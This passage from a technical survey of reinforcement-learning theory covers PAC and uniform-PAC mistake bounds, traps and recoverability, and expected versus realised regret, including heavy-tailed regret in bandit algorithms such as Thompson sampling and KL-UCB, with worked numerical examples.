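Lattimore and colleagues also proved that the growth is almost unavoidable. They used a class of environments that resemble bandits with $N$ levers. One lever is slightly better than the rest, and the environments differ only in which lever it is. An agent has to test each lever about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to tell the small difference from chance. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $N\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$ mistakes in this class. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

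A bound that depends only on the number of environments $N$ can be far too pessimistic for a class with more structure. Covering all Markov decision processes with $S$ states takes a number of environments exponential in $S$, but the number of mistakes needs to grow at most quadratically in $S$, because an observation in one state rules out a large part of the class. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for processes in which each action leads to at most two possible next states.

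### Infinite classes

The result for finite classes extends to infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between their values over all policies and histories. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover a compact class, a modified MERL tests whole balls instead of single environments, and the same bound holds for mistakes larger than $2\varepsilon$. For example, a lever's unknown reward probability can be any number between 0 and 1. But 0.6 and 0.600001 give nearly the same value under any policy, so finitely many probabilities are enough to approximate the class.

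The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no agent has finite sample complexity in it. This is because, for any agent with two actions and any number $M$, an environment can store a table that lists, for each history of fewer than $M$ steps, the action the agent is less likely to take next. The environment gives a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other, and after $M$ steps it always gives 0. The table is finite, so the environment is computable even if the agent is not.

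An agent that knew the table would receive a reward of 1 at each of the $M$ steps. The actual agent receives 1 with probability at most ½ each time, so its value is at most half the optimal value. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, every step except perhaps the last four is a mistake. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no $\Lambda$ bounds the number of mistakes for the whole class. The argument doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the environment, for example through its complexity.

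### What a bound on mistakes leaves open

A sample-complexity bound does not limit when mistakes occur. Two environments may be identical for a billion steps and then differ, and an agent can't tell them apart before they do. An agent that has made no mistakes for a long time may therefore still make most of the mistakes the bound permits.

The bound also does not limit how serious a mistake is, because with $\varepsilon=0.1$ a gap of 0.11 and a gap of 1 each count as one mistake.

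Like asymptotic optimality, the number of mistakes barely reflects the harm done by traps, since opening the wrong door in the two-door environment counts as a single mistake. Minimising this number can even favour falling into a trap. Suppose an agent has 1,000 levers, one of which always gives 1 while the others give 0, and a button that ends all rewards forever. Finding the right lever can take 999 mistakes and pressing the button is only one, so a policy chosen to minimise sample complexity would press the button. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that such classes exist, and attribute the problem to the criterion rather than to MERL, which does not behave this way. This seems right, and it means that low sample complexity is good evidence of good behaviour only in classes where traps are absent or harmless.

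A bound for one fixed $\varepsilon$ doesn't imply convergence either. Suppose two levers give expected rewards of 0.60 and 0.62, and MERL's list contains both this environment and one with the rewards swapped. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, MERL explores only if predictions differ by more than 0.025, so it may pull the worse lever forever. It would then make no mistakes by this measure, but lose 20,000 units of expected reward in a million steps. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would solve the problem for these levers, but not for levers whose expected rewards are closer together.

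The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining fraction $\delta$ of runs. In those runs, an agent may rule out the true environment after unlucky observations and then make mistakes forever.

### All accuracies at once

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proposed a stronger guarantee that removes the dependence on a fixed $\varepsilon$. They studied episodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent acts for $H$ steps and then starts again, so no mistake can do harm beyond its own episode. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the best expected reward for an episode and the expected reward of the policy used in episode $k$. It lies between 0 and $H$. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes with $\Delta_k>\varepsilon$. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

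$$P\bigl(N_\varepsilon\le F(1/\varepsilon,\ln(1/\delta))\ \text{for all }\varepsilon>0\bigr)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that may also depend on $H$ and the numbers of states and actions. An ordinary PAC algorithm may use a different rule for each $\varepsilon$. Here a single algorithm has to satisfy all the bounds in the same run.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds hold. In that case, only finitely many episodes have a gap above any given $\varepsilon$, so $\Delta_k$ converges to 0.

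The guarantee also limits regret, which here is the sum of the gaps $\Delta_k$. Suppose that $N_\varepsilon\le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$, and sort the first $T$ episodes by the size of their gaps. The $j$-th largest gap can be at most $\sqrt{C/j}$, since otherwise too many episodes would exceed some $\varepsilon$. The regret is therefore at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sqrt{C/j}\;\le\;2\sqrt{CT}.$$

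With $C=100$, this is 2,000 after 10,000 episodes (0.2 per episode) and 20,000 after a million (0.02 per episode). The full theorem includes logarithmic factors. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this conversion to derive a regret bound from any uniform-PAC result.

A PAC bound for a single $\varepsilon$ is much weaker. The algorithm may keep a gap just below $\varepsilon$ forever, so its regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Even if the designer knows $T$ and chooses the best $\varepsilon$ for it, a PAC bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ only guarantees regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Conversely, low regret doesn't guarantee a finite number of mistakes. The previous section's policy, which pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has regret of order $\ln T$ but makes infinitely many serious mistakes.

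#### Confidence bounds that never expire

To be uniform-PAC, an algorithm has to keep learning forever without repeatedly returning to bad policies. Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they reach the chosen accuracy. Algorithms designed for low regret often use margins of error of order $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations of an action in a given state and $T$ is the number of episodes so far. If the algorithm stops taking an action, $n$ stays the same while $T$ grows, so the margin widens until the action looks promising again. The algorithm therefore tries every action infinitely often.

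Dann and colleagues use margins of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$ in their algorithm, UBEV. Each action's margin depends only on observations of that action, and with high probability the margins hold for all $n$ at once. UBEV optimistically picks the policy with the highest expected reward that any process consistent with the margins allows. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of $H$ and logarithmic factors.

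In a problem with five states, three actions and ten steps per episode, the constants in three earlier PAC algorithms would have kept them from updating their policy even once in ten million episodes. To compare the algorithms with UBEV in experiments, Dann and colleagues shortened the waiting times of two of them by a factor of 1,000 and of the third by a factor of a million, which invalidated the algorithms' guarantees.

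Later work extended uniform-PAC bounds to processes with too many states to treat each one separately. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers processes in which the value of each action is a linear function of known features. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a similar bound for deterministic dynamics, but its accuracy is limited by a term that measures how far the true values are from linear.

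#### Late mistakes and failed runs

Uniform-PAC algorithms can still choose a very bad policy at a late step. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in every round $t$ stays below a bound that shrinks as $t$ grows. For bandits, the best possible rate is about $1/\sqrt t$. Algorithms that permanently eliminate inferior levers can achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. Optimistic algorithms can't, although some have nearly optimal uniform-PAC bounds. The paper also gives an algorithm with a nearly optimal guarantee of this kind for episodic processes with finitely many states.

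These guarantees still allow an algorithm to fail completely with probability $\delta$. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and sublinear expected regret in all two-lever bandits, which suggests that this possibility of failure is unavoidable. Suppose the levers give a reward with probabilities 0.55 and 0.50, and the algorithm stops pulling the second lever after finitely many pulls. If the second lever's probability were 0.60, the same results could occur with some small positive probability. The algorithm would then abandon the better lever forever, and its expected regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

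Sukenik and Merlis (2026) point out in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* that this proof assumes a deterministic policy. A randomised policy can keep pulling the apparently worse lever with ever smaller probability. As in the earlier example of a strongly optimal policy, these pulls soon stop counting as mistakes, even if there are infinitely many.

One proposal is to bound the expected number of mistakes, $\mathbb{E}[N_\varepsilon]$, where $N_\varepsilon$ now counts the rounds with a mistake. This expectation is the sum over all rounds of the probability of a mistake. If it is finite for every $\varepsilon$, then by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the gap converges to zero almost surely, not just with probability $1-\delta$. By Markov's inequality, the number of mistakes also exceeds $\mathbb{E}[N_\varepsilon]/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. This bound grows faster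 as $\delta$ shrinks than typical PAC bounds do, because it has a factor of $1/\delta$ where they have $\ln(1/\delta)$.

No deterministic policy can keep the expected number of mistakes finite for every accuracy in every bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. Sukenik and Merlis show that Thompson sampling can, so a bound on mistakes is compatible with almost sure convergence, at least in bandits.

### Uniform bounds for general environments

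Dann and colleagues noted that their definition doesn't apply directly to agents that never start a new episode, and called for an extension. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no uniform-PAC bound for general stochastic environments. The closest result is Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 bound, which holds for all $\varepsilon$ at once, but only in finite classes of deterministic environments.

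Running MERL with ever smaller values of $\varepsilon$ would make exploration lose less reward over time, but this does not by itself bound the number of mistakes. If the environments on the list disagree by at most $\Delta$ about the values of the policies MERL considers, each of these policies is within about $2\Delta$ of optimal in the true environment, but only at the start of an exploration phase. A policy that is nearly optimal from the start may, with small probability, lead to a situation where it performs badly, and every step there counts as a mistake. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly explains that bounds for episodes do not carry over to discounted problems without episodes, because a nearly optimal episode can contain steps that are far from optimal. Whether a different analysis could overcome this seems to be an open question.

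*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves the most recent optimality result for general environments, for the agent AIQI. This result also fixes the accuracy $\varepsilon$ beforehand, because AIQI explores at a constant rate that has to suit $\varepsilon$. The guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$, but it gives no number of steps after which the gap is small.

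## Expected and realised regret

Regret is the total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's total reward, counted from the first step. Unlike a count of mistakes, it reflects the size of each loss. Each of the two rewards can be an expectation or the amount received in one run. The choice matters because an agent with very small expected regret may still lose heavily in a few runs.

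### One bandit, several kinds of regret

Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and lever B gives the same reward with probability 0.5. An agent that knows this always pulls A and expects a total reward of 6,000 over 10,000 steps. Another agent flips a fair coin at the start. If the coin lands heads, it pulls B at 100 steps fixed in advance. If the coin lands tails, it pulls B at 500 steps fixed in advance. In both cases it pulls A at all other steps.

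Each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret in expectation, and the agent pulls B 300 times on average, so its expected regret is 30. The pseudo-regret, 0.1 times the number of times the agent actually pulled B, is 10 after heads and 50 after tails. It varies with the agent's choices but excludes the randomness in each pull's reward.

Realised regret includes that luck and has two common definitions. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) subtracts the agent's reward from the 6,000 units that A is expected to bring. The result equals the pseudo-regret minus the noise, so it can be negative if the agent is lucky. *Robustness of anytime bandit policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) instead subtracts the agent's reward from what A would have brought in the same run, assuming that the $i$-th pull of a lever gives the same reward whoever makes it. The agent's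 rewards from A then cancel, and only the steps at which it pulled B contribute noise.

| Kind of regret | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected (over all runs) | 30 | 30 |
| Pseudo-regret | 10 | 50 |
| Realised, against A's expected reward | 10 ± 49 | 50 ± 49 |
| Realised, against A's reward in the same run | 10 ± 7 | 50 ± 16 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The mean regret is the same under all the definitions, but under the usual definition of realised regret, one run is weak evidence of whether the agent chose well.

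Another definition, common where an adversary may set the rewards, compares the agent with the lever that was best in hindsight. This also changes the mean regret. If both levers give a reward of one unit with probability ½, no policy has any pseudo-regret, but after 10,000 steps the better lever in hindsight would on average have yielded about 28 units more than the expected 5,000. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) shows that when two levers are equally good, the expected regret in hindsight is at least of order $\sqrt m$ after $m$ steps, whatever the agent does.

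### The price of a trap

In a general environment $\mu$, the expected regret of a policy $\pi$ after $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu[r_1+\dots+r_m]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[r_1+\dots+r_m].$$

The rival policy $\pi'$ starts at step 1, so it does not share the agent's history. In the two-door environment, an agent behind the wrong door counts as asymptotically optimal but has regret $m$, because the rival is behind the other door.

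Expected regret divided by $m$ is the shortfall in average reward that Hutter's theorem considers. The two-door argument therefore applies here too, and shows that every policy has expected regret of at least $m/2$ in one of the two environments. Since both are computable, no policy has sublinear expected regret in every computable environment.

A missed opportunity can have the same effect as a trap. In the earlier environment with a single bonus, claiming it at step $k$ raises the next $k$ rewards from 0.5 to 1. The best policy for $m$ steps claims it halfway through and gains $m/4$. An agent that claims it at a fixed step $k$ gains only $k/2$, so its regret eventually grows like $m/4$. Every policy has linear regret here, even one that knows the environment, because the best time to claim the bonus depends on $m$.

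In smaller classes of environments, learning is possible and the rates are known fairly well. Leike lists several in his thesis. For bandits with $K$ levers, worst-case regret over $m$ steps is at least of order $\sqrt{Km}$. For Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, it is at least of order $\sqrt{DSAm}$. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and a million steps, that is about 14,000, or 0.014 per step, up to a constant factor. A rate is also known for some environments in which the whole history matters. If one of countably many known functions maps the history to the state of a weakly communicating Markov decision process, an agent that doesn't know which function is right can still achieve regret of about $m^{2/3}$.

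### When asymptotic optimality limits regret

For general environments, the main positive result comes from the 2016 paper on Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues proved that $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m\to0$ under three assumptions:

- The policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean in the true environment $\mu$.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and for every $\varepsilon$ the number of steps $H_k(\varepsilon)$ that covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight grows more slowly than $k$.
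- The environment is recoverable, which means that

$$\sup_{\pi'}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu[V^*_{\mu,k}]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu[V^*_{\mu,k}]\,\Bigr|\to0 ,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the discounted value.

The test for recoverability compares an agent that follows any policy, however bad, until step $k$ and then behaves optimally with an agent that behaves optimally all along. The difference between their expected values from step $k$ on must vanish as $k$ grows.

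Whether this holds depends on the discount. Suppose a corridor of ten steps leads from the wrong door back to the right one. Under the weights $0.95^k$, an agent behind the wrong door loses ten steps' reward, which is 40% of the remaining weight at every time step, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$, which give an effective horizon of about $1.4\sqrt k$. The same ten steps then carry about 15% of the remaining weight at step 1,000 and 0.5% at step one million. They note that every weakly communicating, partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

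Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments, so its expected regret is sublinear in every recoverable environment in the class. This holds even if other environments in the class contain traps, whereas the self-optimising theorem for the mixture agent requires a restriction on the whole class.

#### The idea of the proof

Let $\pi'$ be any rival policy. At a late step $k$,

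$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[V^{\pi'}_k]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[V^*_k]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_k]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^{\pi}_k].$$

The inequality holds because no policy does better than the optimal one. The first approximation follows from recoverability, and the second follows from optimality in mean. Therefore, from some step $t_0$ on, no rival policy's expected discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$.

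Regret, however, is about plain sums up to step $m$. Because the weights never increase, one can write the plain sum as a combination of discounted sums that start at different steps, with coefficients that are never negative. These discounted sums also include rewards after step $m$, which regret ignores. A rival could look good at step $m$ because it has sacrificed those later rewards, but this can add only about one horizon's worth of regret. The result is

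$$R_m\;\le\;t_0+\varepsilon m+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a million steps and weights $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$, the horizon $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is about 9,200 steps, so the regret is at most $t_0$ plus about 19,400. The theorem does not bound $t_0$, so it gives no rate.

A small change to the proof extends the theorem to the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Leike and colleagues warn that the theorem can fail for such horizons, since the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring. This seems too cautious, because optimality in mean already makes such long explorations increasingly unlikely. To adapt the proof, we can assume that the rival behaves optimally after step $m$, since this doesn't affect its reward before then. By recoverability, the rival's expected value at that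 point is close to the agent's, so it can't have sacrificed much future reward. The bound becomes $t_0+3\varepsilon m$, and regret is still sublinear.

The recoverability assumption is harder to drop. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and pressing a button gives a reward of 1 once but lowers all later rewards to 0.5. With geometric discounting and $\gamma=0.7$, pressing the button immediately has a normalised value of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for never pressing it, so the optimal discounted policy presses it. Its regret then grows by 0.1 per step forever.

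#### Two meanings of recovery

Ryabko and Hutter's conditions, from the section on average reward, also require that an agent can recover, but they concern undiscounted reward in individual runs. The 2016 condition concerns an expected discounted value, and neither it nor Ryabko and Hutter's conditions imply the other.

In the coin-flip environment, the best value after action B is either 1 or 0, and its mean is ½, the same as the value after action A. The environment is therefore recoverable in the 2016 sense, although an agent for which that value is 0 never recovers. Ryabko and Hutter's conditions exclude this environment.

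Suppose that catching up after $k$ bad steps takes $\sqrt k$ steps without reward. This loss is negligible compared with $k$, so the environment can still be value-stable. But under the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$, those $\sqrt k$ steps carry 39% of the remaining weight for all large $k$, so the environment isn't recoverable in the 2016 sense. It would be recoverable under a discount with a longer horizon, such as $1/(k(k+1))$.

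### A small mean with a long tail

Sublinear expected regret limits how often an agent can lose a lot, but allows rare disasters. Suppose regret after $m$ steps is $\ln m$ with probability $1-1/m$ and $0.1m$ otherwise. After a million steps, the regret is 13.8 in almost every run and 100,000 in one run in a million. The mean is 13.9 and the standard deviation is about 100.

The bad runs contribute 0.1 to the mean, less than 1% of it, but account for almost all the variance. As $m$ grows, the mean stays within 0.1 of $\ln m$, while the standard deviation grows like $0.1\sqrt m$. Someone comparing algorithms by expected regret would hardly notice if the loss in the bad runs doubled.

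Over a million pulls of a bandit, the noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of at most 500 units, so it can't explain a loss of 100,000. An agent that loses this much must have pulled the wrong lever for most of the run.

### Why the best bandit algorithms have heavy tails

Some of the best-known algorithms behave much like this example. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that an agent that learns reliably in every bandit of a given type must pull each inferior lever at least about $(\ln m)/d$ times in expectation, where $d$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how quickly the lever's rewards show that it is worse than the best one. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm optimised if it attains this minimum. Two examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, which chooses levers by an optimistic estimate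 of their reward.

They proved that for many continuous reward distributions, every optimised algorithm satisfies

$$P(\text{pseudo-regret}>x)\approx\frac1x$$

for all $x$ from a small power of $m$ up to a constant fraction of $m$. The approximation compares logarithms, so it ignores constants and logarithmic factors. By Markov's inequality, an algorithm whose expected regret is of order $\ln m$ can exceed $x$ with probability at most of order $(\ln m)/x$. The tail is therefore about as heavy as the small mean permits.

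For optimised bandit algorithms with such rewards, a direct analysis therefore can't improve much on the earlier bound on realised reward, which came from Markov's inequality.

#### A few unlucky pulls

An example with rewards of 0 or 1 shows the cause. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5, in a run of $m=10^6$ steps. If A gives only zeros at first, an optimised algorithm pulls it about $\ln m/\ln2\approx20$ times, estimates that it is worse than B, and rarely pulls it again. The probability of 20 zeros in a row is $0.4^{20}$, or about $10^{-8}$. This is roughly $m^{-1.32}$, where $1.32\approx\ln0.4/\ln0.5$.

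Fan and Glynn proved that for KL-UCB this exponent is exact in the limit. If A pays with probability 0.51 instead, the exponent is 1.03, so the tail is almost as heavy as $1/x$. Rewards of 0 or 1 give somewhat lighter tails than continuous ones because even a long series of zeros is noticeably less likely under the better lever than under the worse one.

With normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and means of 0.6 and 0.5, a much shorter run of bad luck can mislead the algorithm. About three pulls of A with an average reward of −2.5 are enough, which happens with probability roughly $m^{-1.07}$. Even lower rewards bring the exponent closer to −1, since they are almost equally unlikely for both levers.

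The opposite error, overestimating B, corrects itself because the agent keeps pulling B and soon sees its true average. To cause a linear loss this way, B's rewards would have to be unusually high for a constant fraction of the run, and the probability of that falls exponentially in $m$. Fan and Glynn also proved that when regret is large, the inferior levers' observed averages are still close to their true means, so the error must lie in the estimate of the best lever.

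#### Ordinary runs look harmless

Regret can be far larger than its usual fluctuations suggest. For normal rewards with variance 1 and a difference of 0.1 between the means of two levers, regret under Thompson sampling is typically close to $20\ln m$ after $m$ steps, or about 276 after a million. Near the centre, its distribution is approximately normal with a standard deviation of about 105. A regret of 50,000 is more than 470 standard deviations above the typical value, which would be practically impossible if the whole distribution were normal, but its probability is roughly 1 in 50,000, up to the factors that the theorem ignores. In simulations, Fan and Glynn found that the predicted tails were accurate even for fairly short runs.

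Higher moments show the problem. For any $p>1$, the expected $p$-th power of regret grows at least roughly like $m^{p-1}$, so the mean square grows in proportion to $m$ while the mean grows like $\ln m$.

Expected regret itself can become large if the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong. Suppose KL-UCB is designed for rewards with a variance of 1, but the best lever's rewards have a variance of 2. Very low early rewards are then much more likely than they would be with a variance of 1. The probability of abandoning the best lever for most of the run rises from about $1/m$ to about $1/\sqrt m$, and expected regret rises from order $\ln m$ to at least about $\sqrt m$. As the true variance increases further, the growth of expected regret approaches linear. Correlations between successive rewards have a similar effect.

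If an optimistic algorithm explores $1+b$ times as much, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls to about $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration roughly doubles the expected regret, but it reduces the probability of regret above 100,000 units from the order of $10^{-5}$ to the order of $10^{-10}$. This seems worthwhile for anyone who has only one run.

### Knowing when the run will end

The tail also depends on whether the agent knows $m$ in advance. Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári studied this in 2009, as Salomon and Audibert report. They analysed UCB1, a popular algorithm that pulls the lever with the highest value of

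$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}},$$

where $k$ is the current step and $n$ the number of times the agent has pulled that lever. The probability that its regret exceeds a suitable multiple of $\ln m$ is at most of order $1/(\ln m)^3$. For a million steps this is about 1 in 2,600, up to a constant. For a million million steps it is only eight times smaller. In most bandits, the true probability really does fall as slowly as some power of $1/\ln m$.

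If the agent knows $m$ and uses $\ln m$ instead of $\ln k$ from the start, this probability falls to order $1/m$. The agent explores more in the early steps, when UCB1 may already be settling on the wrong lever.

Salomon and Audibert proved that no algorithm can match this for all bandits with rewards between 0 and 1 unless it is given $m$. If an algorithm learns reliably without being given $m$, then for any constant $C$, the probability that its regret exceeds $C \ln m$ can't fall faster than every power of $1/\ln m$ on all these bandits. Their proof compares two bandits that share a lever. For example, lever A pays with probability 0.5 in both, while lever B pays with probability 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other.

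1. In the bandit where A is best, a good algorithm pulls B only about $\ln N$ times in the first $N$ steps.
2. In the other bandit, B can by chance look like the inferior version during those few pulls. The probability of this falls exponentially in $\ln N$, so it falls only as a power of $N$.
3. Choose $N$ to be a large enough multiple of $\ln m$. By step $N$, the misled agent has already pulled A more often than regret of order $\ln m$ allows.

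For a million steps, $10\ln m$ is 138, so the damage can occur within the first few hundred steps. These failures need not cause much more regret than usual, in contrast to the linear losses in Fan and Glynn's theorem. The obstacle disappears if the agent knows the expected reward of the best lever, because it could then infer from an average of 0.5 from A that a better lever must exist. Even an algorithm that knows $m$ cannot reduce the probability much below $1/m$.

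#### Paying for a lighter tail

Simchi-Levi and colleagues worked out how much an agent's expected regret must increase for its regret to have a lighter tail. They consider algorithms whose expected regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most of order $m^\beta$ in any fixed bandit and at most of order $m^\alpha$ in the worst bandit for each $m$, where $\alpha \ge 1/2$ and $\beta \le \alpha$.

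In a fixed bandit, the best possible probability of regret above $x$ is about $e^{-m^\beta}$ if the agent knows $m$, and about $e^{-x^\beta}$ if it doesn't. When $\beta=0$, which includes all algorithms with logarithmic regret, the exponent grows at most logarithmically, so the probability of large regret falls no faster than a power of $m$. With any $\beta>0$, the probability of regret proportional to $m$ falls faster than every power of $m$. For a million steps and $\beta=\tfrac14$, expected regret is of order $m^\beta\approx 32$ instead of $\ln m\approx 14$, while the probability of regret proportional to $m$ is about $e^{-32}$, or $10^{-14}$. The omitted constants and logarithms could change these figures a great deal, so the figures only indicate the direction of the trade-off.

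Knowing the horizon makes a large difference for losses much smaller than $m$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, a million steps and $x=10{,}000$, the exponent is 1,000 for an agent that knows $m$ and 100 for one that doesn't. An agent that might have to stop at any time needs to reduce its exploration early, when it still has little evidence.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also give algorithms that achieve these rates, using optimistic estimates with larger bonuses for uncertain levers. A well-chosen algorithm of this kind keeps the best possible worst-case expected regret, of order $\sqrt m$, and still has a light tail. It must give up the much smaller logarithmic regret in easy bandits.

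### Realised regret in Markov decision processes

For Markov decision processes, the standard definition of regret compares the agent's realised reward with $mJ^*$, where $J^*$ is the best long-run average. According to Sayedana and colleagues, known algorithms keep this regret to at most order $DS\sqrt{Am}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the process with ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, this bound is about 0.14 per step after a million steps, ten times the lower bound. The guarantee holds with high probability, so the realised average converges to $J^*$ at a rate of $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is faster than the $m^{-1/3}$ that follows from Hutter's theorem.

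In some applications, it is fairer to compare the agent with the optimal policy under the same external events. The manager of a warehouse may want to know how much more the optimal policy would have earned with the demand that actually occurred. Sayedana and colleagues compare this regret with the standard one. The agent's reward appears in both, so the difference is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m r_i^{*}-mJ^* ,$$

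where $r^*_i$ is the reward the optimal policy would have received. The difference doesn't depend on how the agent learns. It is simply the deviation of the optimal policy's reward from its long-run average, which with high probability is at most of order $\sqrt m$, as an earlier section showed.

The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far total reward strays from its expected value along a single endless run. For independent rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the deviation after $m$ steps almost surely comes close to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2m\ln\ln m}$ infinitely often, but stays below any fixed larger multiple from some step on. For a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, this boundary is about 1,100 after a million steps, compared with a standard deviation of 490.

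An algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt m$ under one definition therefore has regret of the same order under the other, up to logarithmic factors. For an algorithm with logarithmic regret, the two definitions can give very different values, because a difference of order $\sqrt m$ is much larger than $\ln m$. The bandit at the start of this section is a small example, where the two realised regrets are 10 ± 49 and 10 ± 7.

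### Regret and realised reward in general environments

Some of these results rely more than others on the simple structure of bandits and Markov processes. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound on noise holds in every environment. In a bandit, removing the noise leaves the pseudo-regret, which depends only on the agent's choices and is never negative. In a general environment, the expected reward at a step also depends on what has happened so far. In the coin-flip environment, the corresponding quantity after action B is about $m/2$ or $-m/2$, even though the agent chose optimally. Some optimal policies in such environments therefore cannot have light-tailed regret, however much they explore.

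The negative results about bandits extend to universal agents. Fan and Glynn compare the true bandit with others in which the best lever is worse, and a large environment class also contains these bandits. A universal agent that achieved the lowest possible expected regret in all of them would have the same heavy tail. No known regret rates show whether the agents that are asymptotically optimal in general environments achieve this minimum. Researchers have proved that some algorithms have light tails in bandits and some extensions, such as bandits in which the rewards of all levers rise and fall together.

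We can still draw a conclusion about realised reward from the 2016 theorem if the environment is also explorable in Ryabko and Hutter's sense, with best average reward $V^*_\mu$. Sublinear expected regret then implies that the agent's expected average reward converges to $V^*_\mu$, so by the earlier result for a single policy with a ceiling, the realised average converges to $V^*_\mu$ in probability.

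Thompson sampling therefore obtains the best realised average, in probability, in every environment of its class that is both recoverable and explorable, even if the class also contains environments with traps. Unlike Ryabko and Hutter's policy, it doesn't need to know in advance how quickly each environment allows recovery, but their policy's realised average converges almost surely. Optimality in mean doesn't guarantee almost sure convergence, since the earlier policy that pulls the worse lever in random blocks also satisfies the conditions of the 2016 theorem.

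## Criteria that score the whole distribution of reward

The agents in the previous sections are judged by expected reward, and most also use it to choose their actions. A designer can instead make the agent compare policies by the whole distribution of realised reward, including its spread and worst outcomes. The theory of mixture agents applies unchanged to some of these criteria, but even its simplest results fail for others.

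### Six criteria and a coin flip

Let $X$ be the realised reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps. Six common criteria are:

- **Mean minus a variance penalty:** $\mathbb{E}[X]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, for a chosen $\lambda>0$.
- **Target probability:** $P(X\ge c)$, for a chosen total $c$.
- **Conditional value at risk:** the mean of $X$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.
- **Exponential utility:** $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\theta X}]$, for a chosen $\theta>0$. The equally good certain reward is $-\tfrac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, called the certainty equivalent. For small $\theta$ it is close to the mean minus $\tfrac\theta2$ times the variance.
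- **Worst case over the class:** the lowest value $V^\pi_\nu$ that the policy has in any environment $\nu$ of the class.
- **Expected logarithmic growth:** $\tfrac1m\mathbb{E}[\ln(W_m/W_0)]$, where $W_m$ is the agent's wealth after $m$ rounds of investing or betting.

Over 100 steps of the earlier coin-flip environment, action A gives a total reward of 50, while action B gives 100 or 0 with equal probability.

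| Criterion | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 50 | 50 |
| Mean minus 0.01 times the variance | 50 | 25 |
| Probability of at least 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of runs | 50 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent for $\theta=0.02$ | 50 | 28 |
| Worst case, coin flip inside one environment | 50 | 50 |
| Worst case, two deterministic environments | 50 | 0 |

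A target can also favour risk. With a target of 60, A is certain to fail, so B scores higher. The worst-case criterion averages over chance within each environment, so it penalises B only if the coin flip represents uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

One can also fix the probability and maximise the target. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) mention that a designer might aim for the highest expected reward or for the largest total reward that the agent can guarantee with a given probability. At a probability of 90%, the largest guaranteed reward is 50 for A and 0 for B.

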